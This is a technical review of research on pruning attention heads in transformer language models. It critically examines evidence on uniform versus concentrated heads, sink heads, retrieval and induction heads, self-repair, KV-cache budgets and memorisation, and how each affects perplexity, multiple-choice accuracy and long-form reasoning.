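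The evidence on early layers is mixed. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, disabled attention between tokens in eight of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so each token in those layers could read only its own value vector. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests fell from 65.6% to 60.4% when they did this in the top eight layers. It fell to 32.7% when they did it in the bottom eight, so the model needs its early heads as a group.

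Many heads can be removed individually with little effect. When Sok and colleagues zeroed one head at a time in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, removals in the early layers had little effect on MMLU. *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that removing a single head from GPT-2 changed its perplexity by less than 0.1 bits for 95% of heads, but removing head 10 in the first layer raised it from 5.47 to 7.27. Because the paper gives the changes in bits, these values are probably base-2 logarithms, which would mean that ordinary perplexity rose from about 44 to about 154.

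#### Entropy as a pruning score

The closest thing to the missing test is *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), which combines entropy with the gradient score of Michel and colleagues:

$$\text{score}_h = \alpha\,\hat{G}_h + (1-\alpha)(1-\hat{H}_h)$$

Here $\hat{G}_h$ is the head's gradient score and $\hat{H}_h$ is its attention entropy, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. The method removes the heads with the lowest scores first, so if two heads have the same gradient score, it removes the one with more even attention first. The main experiments used BERT on eight language-understanding tests, on which the unpruned model averages 86.8.

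| Average score after removing | 10% of heads | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 85.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 |
| Heads chosen by entropy alone | 86.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Heads chosen by gradient score | 86.4 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| Heads chosen by the combined score | 86.5 | 85.2 | 81.4 |

The combined score did slightly better than the gradient score, and in Llama-2-7B it improved average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests by up to 10.5%. This suggests that evenness gives some information about which heads can be removed with little harm. But part of the gain may come from tuning, because $\alpha$ could vary with the task and the share of heads removed. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the combined score is nearly identical to the gradient score, so a search over $\alpha$ will rarely do worse than the gradient score on the data used for the search.

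The row for entropy alone matters most here, but the order in which it removes heads is ambiguous. The paper says this baseline removes the most concentrated heads first. However, its score, "attention deficit", is one minus the normalized entropy, so removing the heads with the smallest deficit would remove the most even heads first. At 30%, the baseline did six points worse than random removal. This supports Liu and colleagues if the concentrated heads went first, because it means those heads matter more than average, but it is the best evidence against them if the even heads went first.

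Even a clear result would be only a partial answer, because BERT reads text in both directions and doesn't predict the next token, and the entropy is averaged over all the rows of the attention matrix. The paper also proves a bound that doesn't increase when a perfectly even head is removed, but the bound is on the gap between a pruned model's loss on its training sample and its loss on new data, which can be small even when both losses are high.

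#### Even attention in the top layers

Liu and Liu offer a theoretical reason why attention in the top layers might be both uniform and useless. They prove that as the vectors of all tokens in a layer become parallel, the attention scores between them become equal, so attention becomes uniform and the head only averages vectors that are already alike. A head in that state would match Liu and colleagues' description of head 43.

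Real top layers don't seem to reach this limit. Sok and colleagues found that attention to the first token is strongest in the deeper layers, and Chen and colleagues' entropy maps show a final drop near the output. The first token's vector also differs from the others, so a head can single it out even when the rest are nearly parallel. The theorem therefore describes a head in an extreme case better than it explains why the top layers are easy to prune.

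Their experiments do show that the top layers can lose much of their attention. Liu and Liu scaled the attention output that each pruned layer still added to the residual stream by a factor between 0 (no output) and 1 (full output), chosen to minimise perplexity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best factors for the eight layers, from the top down, were 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0. Accuracy on the multiple-choice tests was 64.0% with this scaling and 60.4% with full output, so letting every token read only itself was worse than removing most of that output.

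### Removing sink heads

A head that gives nearly all its attention weight to the first token is a heavy-hitter head under Liu and colleagues' definition. If concentrated attention were a sign that a head is important, removing such heads should make the model's predictions noticeably worse.

Sok and colleagues removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and found that removing heads with high first-token scores hardly affected MMLU accuracy. Removing heads with low scores had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy, especially in Gemma, which has only 272 heads. The low-scoring group includes heads that spread their attention evenly, because in a long text they give the first token almost no attention. It also includes heads that concentrate on a token other than the first, so the comparison can't separate the two kinds.

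They then removed many heads at once. They ranked the heads by their average first-token weight on MMLU questions and zeroed the top-ranked ones outside the first and last layers for every later test. This pruning is static, whereas Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose which heads to remove for each input.

The paper reports pruning ratios of 12.5% and 25%. When whole blocks are removed, including their feed-forward networks, 12.5% means 4 of Gemma-3-4B's 34 blocks. The paper never defines the ratio for heads, but its procedure ranks individual heads, so the ratio is most likely a share of heads. That would be about 34 of Gemma's 272 heads at 12.5% and 256 of Llama's 1,024 at 25%. A share of parameters would be a far larger cut. Attention holds so few of Gemma's parameters that removing 12.5% of the model's parameters this way means removing attention from 23 of 34 layers. When Sok and colleagues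 tried that, perplexity rose to 2.5 million.

| Model | Ratio | Perplexity (WikiText-2) | Eight multiple-choice tests | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 10.21 → 11.27 | 64.8 → 64.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 25% | 10.21 → 16.03 | 64.8 → 62.4 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% | 7.71 → 11.25 | 67.3 → 66.9 | 49.1 → 44.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 7.71 → 20.55 | 67.3 → 63.1 | – |
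| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 17.31 → 19.87 | 64.9 → 64.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 17.31 → 34.87 | 64.9 → 60.2 | – |

The multiple-choice results agree with those of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who could zero 8.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads, chosen by first-token weight, before MMLU accuracy fell by more than 1%. With 12.5% of heads zeroed, Sok and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 65.3% to 63.4%.

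As controls, Sok and colleagues used two other pruning scores, one based on the size of a head's weights (Mag-SP) and one that also takes account of the size of its inputs (Wanda-SP). With 25% of its heads removed, Llama averaged 40.3% on the multiple-choice tests using Mag-SP, 57.2% using Wanda-SP and 63.1% using the sink score. They did not include a control that removed random heads, so the sink score's advantage could come partly from the other two scores being poor.

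Taken with *Deja Vu*, these results mean that a head isn't necessary just because its attention is concentrated. Liu and colleagues' method would probably drop many of the same heads, because it keeps heads with long outputs and a sink's value vector is usually short. The experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Sok and colleagues can both be right, but the description of the skippable heads as the uniform ones is wrong or at least incomplete.

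### Why perplexity and accuracy disagree

With 25% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads removed, Wanda-SP gave a much better perplexity than the sink score (10.75 against 20.55), but its accuracy was six points lower on average and 18 points lower on MMLU (34.4% against 52.4%).

Multiple-choice accuracy and perplexity measure different kinds of damage. Suppose a model gives a question's four options probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and pruning cuts each of them to a third. The model still chooses the first option, so accuracy is unchanged, but the loss on the right answer rises by 1.1 nats. If this happened at every token, perplexity would triple. Llama's rise in perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55 corresponds to an extra loss of 0.98 nats per token, and a model's loss can rise that much without changing its ranking of the answers.

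The average loss can also rise only slightly when a few tokens get much worse and most are unaffected. The perplexity of 10.75 amounts to an extra 0.33 nats per token, averaged over Wikipedia text. MMLU depends on one token in each question, the letter of the answer, and Wanda-SP may have damaged the model's predictions for that kind of token.

The choice of text may also explain some of the disagreement. Sok and colleagues ranked heads using MMLU questions but measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. A head that mostly attends to the first token in a multiple-choice question could be useful in an encyclopedia article, in which case removing it would hurt perplexity more than accuracy.

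Changes in multiple-choice accuracy and perplexity did not predict the damage to written answers. In Qwen3-4B, 12.5% pruning lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 0.6 points and raised perplexity by 15%, but the school-maths score fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. Of the three models at this ratio, Llama-3.1-8B had the largest rise in perplexity, 46%, but the smallest fall in maths score.

Liu and Liu found the same gap with their top-layer method:

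| Model | Heads removed | Six multiple-choice tests | Five tests with written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1/4 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 43.1 → 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1/4 | 65.7 → 64.6 | 39.1 → 32.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1/7 | 67.6 → 66.8 | 49.3 → 38.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1/7 | 69.1 → 69.0 | 51.2 → 36.6 |

They attribute the difference largely to length. A trivia answer usually ends within 16 tokens, while a school-maths solution can take 256, and each new token depends on the ones before it. If pruning added a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, it would spoil 1.6% of the 16-token answers and 23% of the 256-token ones. This fits the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 13% of its trivia score and 27% of its maths score. A model can therefore pick the right next token 99.9% of the time and still be noticeably worse at writing long answers.

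A pruned model with relatively low perplexity can also fail at a specific task. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 in several ways and tested it on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, which should be Mary. The full model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 94.8% of cases and had a perplexity of 11.5 on simple stories. Removing 30% of the feed-forward neurons by weight size raised perplexity to 74.6, and removing 30% of the heads at random raised it to 140.1. Yet the model with neurons removed was right only 17.7% of the time, because it systematically ranked the wrong name higher, while the model with random heads removed was right 36.4% of the time. Removing the 30% of heads with the smallest query weights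 raised perplexity the least, to 23.4, but name accuracy still fell to 51.4%, about chance.

### Active on one text, dormant on another

A head chosen for removal on one kind of text may be needed on another. Guo and colleagues tested this on layer 16, head 25 of Llama-2-7B, which is active on computer code but attends mostly to the sink token on Wikipedia text. They set the head's value vectors to zero and measured the change in the model's loss. Removing the head strongly affected the loss on code from GitHub but made no difference on Wikipedia text.

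Scores based on the first token are especially sensitive to the choice of test. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues adjusted the thresholds in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct so that each score flagged 15% of heads on each of three tests. For first-token weight, the threshold had to be 0.077 on MMLU, 0.265 on PIQA and 0.109 on WinoGrande. The flagged heads were mostly in later layers on MMLU, including more than 60% of the heads in layer 23, but on PIQA they included more than half of the heads in layer 3. For the relative output norm, the three thresholds lay between 0.435 and 0.473, and the share of heads flagged in each layer was stable across tests, though the individual heads may have differed.

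In the older models that Michel and colleagues tested, the effect of removing a head on one test set correlated at above 0.5 with its effect on a test set from a different domain. The heads that mattered most on one set also tended to matter on the other, so important heads may be easier to identify in general than unimportant ones.

In the largest static removal, the choice of heads closely fit one kind of text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, froze all the weights of three models and trained only an on-off switch for each head. The training penalised switches left on and any rise in loss on WikiText.

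| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity, all heads | Perplexity, trained switches | Perplexity, same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |

A model can lose 61% of its heads without doing worse on WikiText, but the random control shows that this works only if the heads are well chosen. The result is narrow because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the switches and measured perplexity on different parts of the same dataset, WikiText. Perplexity was lower than the full model's, which suggests that the switches adapted the models to encyclopedia text, much as a little extra training would. When they trained the switches on Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a different and larger set of heads survived, with 642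 left in GPT-2-XL instead of 471.

The WikiText-pruned models also became worse at reciting their training data, which WikiText doesn't measure. Given the first 16 tokens, GPT-2-XL could continue 5,590 known training passages word for word before pruning and 315 afterwards. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro intended this, since a model that recites its training data is a privacy risk. The drop also means that 729 "redundant" heads were involved in nearly all of the model's verbatim recall.

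### Removed heads that look uniform

When experiments compare attention patterns before and after pruning, the removal method can make deleted heads look uniform. Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed heads from GPT-2 by setting their query, key and value weights to zero. This makes every attention score zero, and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. A deleted head therefore appears perfectly uniform, even though it outputs nothing.

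The effect shows up in individual heads. In the name sentences, removed heads gave 0.067 of their attention weight to the right name and 0.133 to the wrong one. Even attention over 15 tokens would give the same values, 1/15 and 2/15, because the wrong name occurs twice in each sentence.

It also distorts averages. With 70% of heads removed, the average entropy over all heads rose from 2.01 to 3.56 nats, the effective support grew from 11 to about 51 tokens, and the weight on the first token fell from 0.42 to 0.10. The deleted heads alone could explain the rise in entropy, so it doesn't show that the surviving heads' attention became more diffuse. With the surviving 30% unchanged, the average would still reach 3.56 nats if the deleted heads averaged 4.2, which is about what equal attention scores would give over texts of 180 tokens. Removing heads at random gave nearly the same entropy, 3.54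 nats, as expected if the number of deleted heads determined it.

Zeroing only a head's output, as Sok and colleagues did, leaves its attention weights unchanged, so this problem doesn't arise. Averaging over only the surviving heads also avoids it, but the average can then rise just because low-entropy heads were removed. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro averaged this way for memorised text and found that entropy per head rose from 1.27 to 3.53 nats in GPT-2-XL. They argue that removing low-entropy heads can't explain the rise, because their training objective didn't use entropy. But the switches could still have removed mostly low-entropy heads, because heads that attend mostly to a sink token have low entropy and are often dispensable.

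The entropies of all 1,200 heads added up to 1,528 nats before pruning, and those of the 471 survivors added up to 1,664 nats afterwards. The survivors' total before pruning was at most 1,528 nats, so their entropy rose by at least 0.29 nats per head on average. The remaining 1.97 nats of the rise in mean entropy could come from selection or from the survivors becoming still more diffuse. If much of it came from selection, the 729 heads that GPT-2-XL could do without on WikiText were mainly concentrated ones, which would be the opposite of what the claim about uniform heads implies.

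### Compensation by other heads

When a head is removed, later parts of the model often compensate for some of the damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this by comparing the head's direct effect, which is how much its output by itself raises the score of the correct next token, with how much that score falls when the head is removed. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3.

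An experimenter who saw only the fall of 0.2 would underestimate the head's effect by more than half. This weakens every test that removes one head at a time, including the finding that most heads can be removed individually. Michel and colleagues saw a sign of the problem in 2019. They removed heads in order of the damage each had done when removed alone, and this worked less well than the gradient score, even though it measured each head's effect directly.

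One source of compensation is a head that normally counteracts other heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict. Unlike most heads, it makes the model's prediction less certain, possibly to prevent overconfident mistakes. If an earlier head that promotes a token is removed, head 7 suppresses that token less, so it appears to compensate for the missing head.

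Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation works like this. In their account, nothing in the model switches on in response to the loss. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of a signal gradually, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to the value it would have for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the correct answer at each step. The contribution followed a straight line:

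$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

They call a component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ a counterweight. It always opposes the signal, in proportion to the signal's strength. Suppose an early head adds 2 to the right answer's score and a counterweight subtracts half of whatever that head adds. The net effect is 1. Removing the early head lowers the score by 1 instead of 2, so the counterweight seems to have repaired half of the damage. Removing the counterweight alone raises the score by 1. Removing both lowers the score by 1, the same as removing the early head alone.

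Most of their evidence comes from single neurons in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 81 components they tested there, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Their evidence for heads comes only from the name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all as counterweights. They also point out that zeroing a component sets $\lambda$ to a different value for each input, so two zeroing experiments on the same head may remove different amounts of its signal.

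If this account holds for heads in larger models, adding up the results of single removals could understate the harm of removing many heads at once. In the example, removing one head lowers the score by 1 and removing the other raises it by 1, which adds up to no change, but removing both lowers the score by 1. Removing several heads that do the same job could also do more harm than single removals suggest, because none would be left to make up for the loss. This may apply to Sok and colleagues' early-layer result in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Removing one even head from an early layer may do little because other even heads in the layer carry much the same average, but removing all of them could still be harmful.

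## Tests of copying, recall and reasoning after heads are removed

Most of the removal experiments above scored models on general text or multiple-choice questions, which give little information about abilities such as copying a name out of a long document. When researchers tested copying, recall and reasoning directly, removing the same heads often left one score almost unchanged and drastically lowered another.

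### Heads that copy from the context

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that let a model find a fact in a long text. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, planting a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long, unrelated document and asking a question that only this sentence could answer. As the model wrote its answer, they checked which token each head weighted most. A head scored a hit if that token was in the planted sentence and matched the token the model was writing. The head's retrieval score is its number of hits divided by the length of the planted sentence in tokens.

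They averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with documents of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head. In models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, 3% to 6% of heads were above this threshold, and 45% to 73% had an average score of zero.

A version of Llama-2-7B that can read 80,000 tokens scored 63.6 on the test with its top 20 retrieval heads masked, against 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. Scores fell below 50 when more than 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, were masked. The models still wrote fluently, but they left out part of the planted fact or invented a different one, such as a recommendation to go to the beach.

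A retrieval head fits the description of a heavy-hitter head while it is copying. *DySCO* (2026), a method for long-context models, describes these heads as concentrating their attention on an earlier occurrence of the token being generated. But the retrieval score depends only on which token gets the most weight, so a head with nearly uniform attention can also score a hit. For example, it could give the right token 2% of its weight and spread the rest evenly over thousands of others.

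A retrieval head's attention can also stay concentrated when the head stops copying. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads attended mainly to the attention sink at the start of the input, so they still counted as heavy-hitter heads. Wu and colleagues didn't sort the random heads by how evenly they spread their attention, so the result shows that most heads aren't needed for lookup, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing uniform ones.

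They also ran other tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 1,024 heads:

| Test | All heads | 100 retrieval heads masked | 100 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| MMLU, reasoning in writing first | 43.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| School maths (GSM8K), reasoning in writing first | 45.1 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| Questions about recent news articles | 55.7 | 32.3 | 55.4 |

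Removing either retrieval heads or random heads lowered the model's answer-only MMLU score by three points. When the model had to write out its reasoning first, removing the retrieval heads lowered MMLU to chance and the maths score to nearly zero. A step-by-step solution has to refer back to the numbers in the question, and without these heads the model made up prices instead of using the ones given. Removing random heads also hurt reasoning, cutting the maths score by more than half, but it did not affect the score on the news questions.

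### Which heads copy changes from token to token

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), Lin, Li and colleagues asked whether a fixed list of retrieval heads captures which heads copy at each step. For every token, they ran the model once, noted which heads were copying, switched those off, and ran the model again for the same token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were copying at a typical step, but 238 copied at least once. The overlap between consecutive steps was low, equivalent to two sets of 13 heads sharing about six.

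Masking these heads made the model fail at nearly every document length and position. Masking the same number of heads from a fixed top-20 list, or at random, caused failures only in some cases. Other heads, including several from the fixed list, began to attend to the planted fact, but accuracy still dropped from 1.0 to 0 as the number of masked heads per token rose to 20.

The selection is harsh because it targets the heads attending to the answer at that moment. Still, the result fits earlier evidence that a model needs different heads for different inputs.

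### The measure can reverse the result

A related kind of head, the induction head, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs summarize the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they removed the chosen heads by replacing their outputs with mean values. Some heads score highly as both kinds, so when they removed heads of one kind, they kept the top heads of the other.

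Yin and Steinhardt tested models on 19 tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads caused a large drop in performance. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which earlier researchers had used as a sign of learning from context. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. Induction heads are good candidates for heavy-hitter heads because they attend to a specific token, but whether a model needs them depends on the measure.

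### Giving each head its own memory budget

Fu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Heads Matter*, kept all the heads but gave them different amounts of KV cache. The model reads the whole prompt normally and then discards most of the stored keys and values. To decide how much each head keeps, they planted facts that require a step of reasoning. For example, the text gives John's and Mary's ages and favourite activities, and the question asks for the favourite activity of the younger one. If the correct answer is $N$ tokens long, a head earns credit whenever one of its $N$ most heavily weighted tokens is in that answer, in proportion to the weight. Its budget in tokens is

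$$b_h = \Big(b - \frac{b}{\beta}\Big) + S_h\,\frac{b}{\beta}\,n$$

where $b$ is the average budget, $n$ the number of heads and $S_h$ the head's share of all credit. The setting $\beta$ controls how much of the budget depends on credit. With $b = 128$, $\beta = 1.01$ and 1,024 heads, a head with 1% of the credit keeps about 1,300 tokens, while a head with none keeps about one. Every head also keeps the last eight prompt tokens. For a head without credit, this comes close to removal during generation.

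The table gives average scores on six question-answering tests whose prompts average 8,683 tokens. Every compressed model kept an average of 128 tokens per head, or 1.5% of the average prompt.

| Budget per head | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 32.90 | 32.98 |
| The same for every head | 26.43 | 26.65 |
| Varied within a layer by how concentrated attention is | 28.52 | 28.09 |
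| By retrieval score | 30.38 | 31.01 |
| By retrieval and reasoning credit | 32.00 | 31.41 |

The last method kept 97% of the full score in Llama and 95% in Mistral. Budgets based on what heads retrieve did better than budgets based on how concentrated their attention is, though the comparison is imperfect because the concentration method had to give each layer the same total. Fu and colleagues also tried eight values of $\beta$ and reported the best result, which slightly favours their method. Llama-3 may save less memory than the 1.5% figure suggests because its heads share keys and values in groups of four. If each head stores its own selection, the total could reach about 6% of the original cache.

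Losses on some tests were larger than the average. On summaries of government reports, Llama's score fell from 28.7 to 21.8 and Mistral's from 32.9 to 24.3. One would expect broad attention to help here, because a summary has to draw on the whole document. But most of the loss probably comes from the tiny cache, since equal budgets gave even lower scores (19.8 for Llama and 20.8 for Mistral).

Results on long prompts also may not carry over to long answers. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) compared several ways of compressing the cache on problems with short prompts and long reasoning. No method was consistently best for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and small caches sometimes made models write longer reasoning, which offset some of the saving.

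### Verbatim recall

When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed heads that were redundant on WikiText, perplexity on WikiText improved, but GPT-2-XL lost nearly all its verbatim recall. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first $k$ tokens and always choosing the most probable next token, reproduced the next $k$ exactly. They used $k$ = 16, 32 and 50, and chose which heads to remove once with WikiText and once with Lambada. The number of memorised passages fell by 44% to 94% across the three models.

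| Passages recalled, $k = 16$ | All heads | Heads chosen on WikiText removed | Heads chosen on Lambada removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 5,590 | 315 | 1,334 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 20,000 | 4,726 | 8,094 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 20,000 | 4,221 | 8,500 |

This is the most direct check of whether a pruned model still picks the same next token. GPT-2-XL kept 5.6% of its passages after the WikiText pruning. If every token had the same chance of surviving, that chance would be about 84%, since $0.84^{16}$ is roughly 0.06. For Pythia-6.9B it would be about 91%. On these passages, then, pruning changed roughly one token in six for GPT-2-XL and one in eleven for Pythia-6.9B, although WikiText perplexity did not get worse.

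Removing the same number of heads at random reduced recall by similar amounts in the Pythia models, to 5,365 and 4,905 passages in the WikiText comparison. Recall therefore seems to suffer from losing heads in general, and what the trained choice protects is the benchmark score. (The random-removal counts for GPT-2-XL are identical for 729 and 558 removed heads, so one set may be a copying error.)

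As evidence that ordinary language modelling held up, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report only WikiText perplexity for the heads chosen on WikiText and only Lambada scores for those chosen on Lambada, so either pruned model might do badly on the other's benchmark. They acknowledge that the two benchmarks may not reflect abilities such as factual recall or reading long documents.

The attention measurements give some support to the heavy-hitter idea. Heads put more than 95% of their weight on a single token more often on memorised passages than on other text, 1.4 times as often in Pythia-2.8B and 1.8 times as often in GPT-2-XL. After pruning, this difference shrank along with the models' confidence in the memorised words. The evidence is correlational, and the measure would also count heads that put more than 95% of their weight on an attention sink.

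### Removing one head to improve reasoning

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, zeroed every head in four layers of four models, one at a time, and tested each pruned model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems. In three of the models, removing head 3 of the first layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Surveys found many heads in first layers that spread attention evenly, but the paper reports no attention patterns, so this head's type is unknown.

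Removing other heads seemed to help. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small maths model, removing head 0 of layer 15 raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some heads add redundant or harmful information.

Chance could produce a gain of this size. MATH500 has only 38 questions on counting and probability. Suppose removing any one head changes the outcome on eight of them, with gains and losses equally likely. The net change then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8} = 2.8$ questions, or 7.4 percentage points. Even if no head were better to remove than any other, the largest gain among this model's 48 heads would typically be about 2.2 standard deviations, or 16 points.

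The results for the 12 heads in layer 21 of the same model fit this explanation. Removing head 9 raised accuracy on counting and probability from 63% to 82%. On the other 462 questions, weighting each subject by its size, the model without head 9 scored 74.5% and the intact model scored 74.9%. When the heads were removed one at a time, the geometry score rose for eleven of them and stayed the same for the twelfth. It is more likely that the intact model was unlucky on the 41 geometry questions than that eleven of the 12 heads harm performance on geometry.

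#### Choosing the head for each question

Nguyen and colleagues' actual method, SPRINT, guards against some of this by choosing heads with separate data. They removed heads one at a time in five layers of the small maths model and recorded which removals led to correct answers on 1,500 training questions. They then trained a vector $v_j$ for each head, and a mapping from each question to a vector $q$, to minimise

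$$-\log\frac{\sum_{j \in C} e^{-\lVert q - v_j\rVert^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\lVert q - v_j\rVert^2}}$$

where $C$ is the set of heads whose removal gave a correct answer to that question. This pulls a question towards those heads, and a second term pushes apart heads whose removals have similar effects. For a new question, SPRINT removes the nearest head. If it can make $N$ attempts, it uses the $N$ nearest heads, one per attempt.

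On MATH500 and GSM8K, SPRINT got at least one correct answer in $N$ attempts more often than either sampling $N$ answers from the intact model or removing random heads, for nearly every $N$. Selection on the test questions can't explain this, but an oracle that knows the answer checks the attempts, so a model that varies its answers scores better than one that repeats itself, even if it is no more accurate on average. The pruned models also always chose the most probable token, while the intact model sampled its tokens. Nguyen and colleagues don't compare SPRINT with the intact model choosing the most probable token, so this difference could explain part of the gain at $N = 1$.

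*Thought Anchors* (2025) tested "receiver" heads, which focus their attention on particular earlier sentences in a reasoning model's reasoning. In a model with 1,920 heads, removing 128 made no significant difference to accuracy on MATH problems, whether or not they were receiver heads. Accuracy was 28% after removing 512 receiver heads and 37% after removing 512 others. Removing receiver heads reduced accuracy more, but accuracy fell in both cases and the test used only 32 problems.

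### Before saying that quality is preserved

Needle-in-a-haystack tests measure lookup, but they are of little use for assessing uniform heads, which average over the whole text. The RULER benchmark, as *QEvict* (2026) describes it, also includes question answering and tasks that require combining information from across a text or following a chain of variables. The tasks that combine information are the natural place to look for harm from removing uniform heads. Instruction following should also be tested. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) reports that pruning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 30% cut its score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 0.74 to 0.41, while language modelling was the last ability to decline.

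The model should also write its answers, and the tester should compare the same questions before and after pruning. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, kept only the questions that Qwen3-8B could answer both in writing and as multiple choice, and then pruned half of its weights. For 28% of these questions, the pruned model could still pick the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. The first token of the right answer was typically the third or fourth most probable, which is high enough to pass a multiple-choice test but too low for the model to write the answer.

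Scores need room to fall. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, rescale every score so that guessing counts as zero:

$$c = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

In Shrestha and colleagues' experiments, removing half of LLaMA-2-7B's heads lowered its MMLU score from 41.8% to 35.6%. The score fell by 15%, but the margin above chance, which is 25% on MMLU, fell by 37%. Wang and Bagci leave out any test on which the intact model covers less than 40% of the distance from chance to a perfect score. This rule would exclude MMLU for both LLaMA-2-7B, which covers 22% of that distance, and OPT-66B, which covers 2%.

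Researchers damaged eight models by pruning weights, removing neurons or layers, and lowering numerical precision, but did not remove individual heads. Among the national capitals a model knew beforehand, it tended to lose first those that appeared less often in a large sample of training text, so a test suite of common facts will miss early losses. Long reasoning, code and similar tasks had no consistent place in the order of failure, so long answers need their own tests.

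Finally, the tests need a control for the choice of heads. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one head cut a model's GSM8K accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%, and a second model's from 68.8% to 1.4%. But removing a single randomly chosen early head, one of three tested, lowered the second model's accuracy by 45 points. The paper draws no conclusion from the result and calls for 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers, along with a check on whether the model still answers in the required format. For the claim about uniform heads, the random heads should come from the same layers as the uniform ones, and the tester should choose the uniform heads using text that appears in none of the tests.

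## Whether the two roles hold during and after fine-tuning

Most language models in use have been fine-tuned, so the claim about uniform heads is of limited use unless it still holds after fine-tuning. In *SparseLoRA* (2025), Khaki, Li and colleagues accept the claim for text generation but argue that heads behave differently during fine-tuning. This could happen for two reasons. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which might turn a uniform head into a heavy-hitter one. It also runs the model on whole texts at once, so many tokens have to share one choice of which heads to keep, which would cause problems even if the weights never changed. Khaki and colleagues' evidence is about this sharing, while evidence about the weights comes from comparing models before and after fine-tuning.

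### Many tokens, one choice of heads

Khaki and colleagues plotted the attention of three heads for the last nine tokens of one text. For the final token, one head spreads its attention evenly and the other two concentrate theirs, much as in the fruit-shipping picture. The patterns differ for earlier tokens, and a head that spreads its attention evenly for one token can concentrate it for another.

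The figure presents its final row as generation and all nine rows as fine-tuning, but both come from a single attention matrix, so no weight changed between them. During generation, a system like *Deja Vu* could pick different heads for each of the nine tokens. The figure therefore fits Liu and colleagues' view that the useful heads change from token to token, and it suggests why their method doesn't carry over to training.

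Suppose 80% of the heads can be skipped for each token, the highest figure in *Deja Vu*, and the sets of skippable heads are independent across tokens. In a nine-token text, the share of heads that can be skipped for every token is then $0.8^9$, or 13%. For 100 tokens it is effectively zero. If the same heads were needed for every token, the share would stay at 80% at any text length. The shifting set of copying heads in Lin and colleagues' study suggests that real models fall in between.

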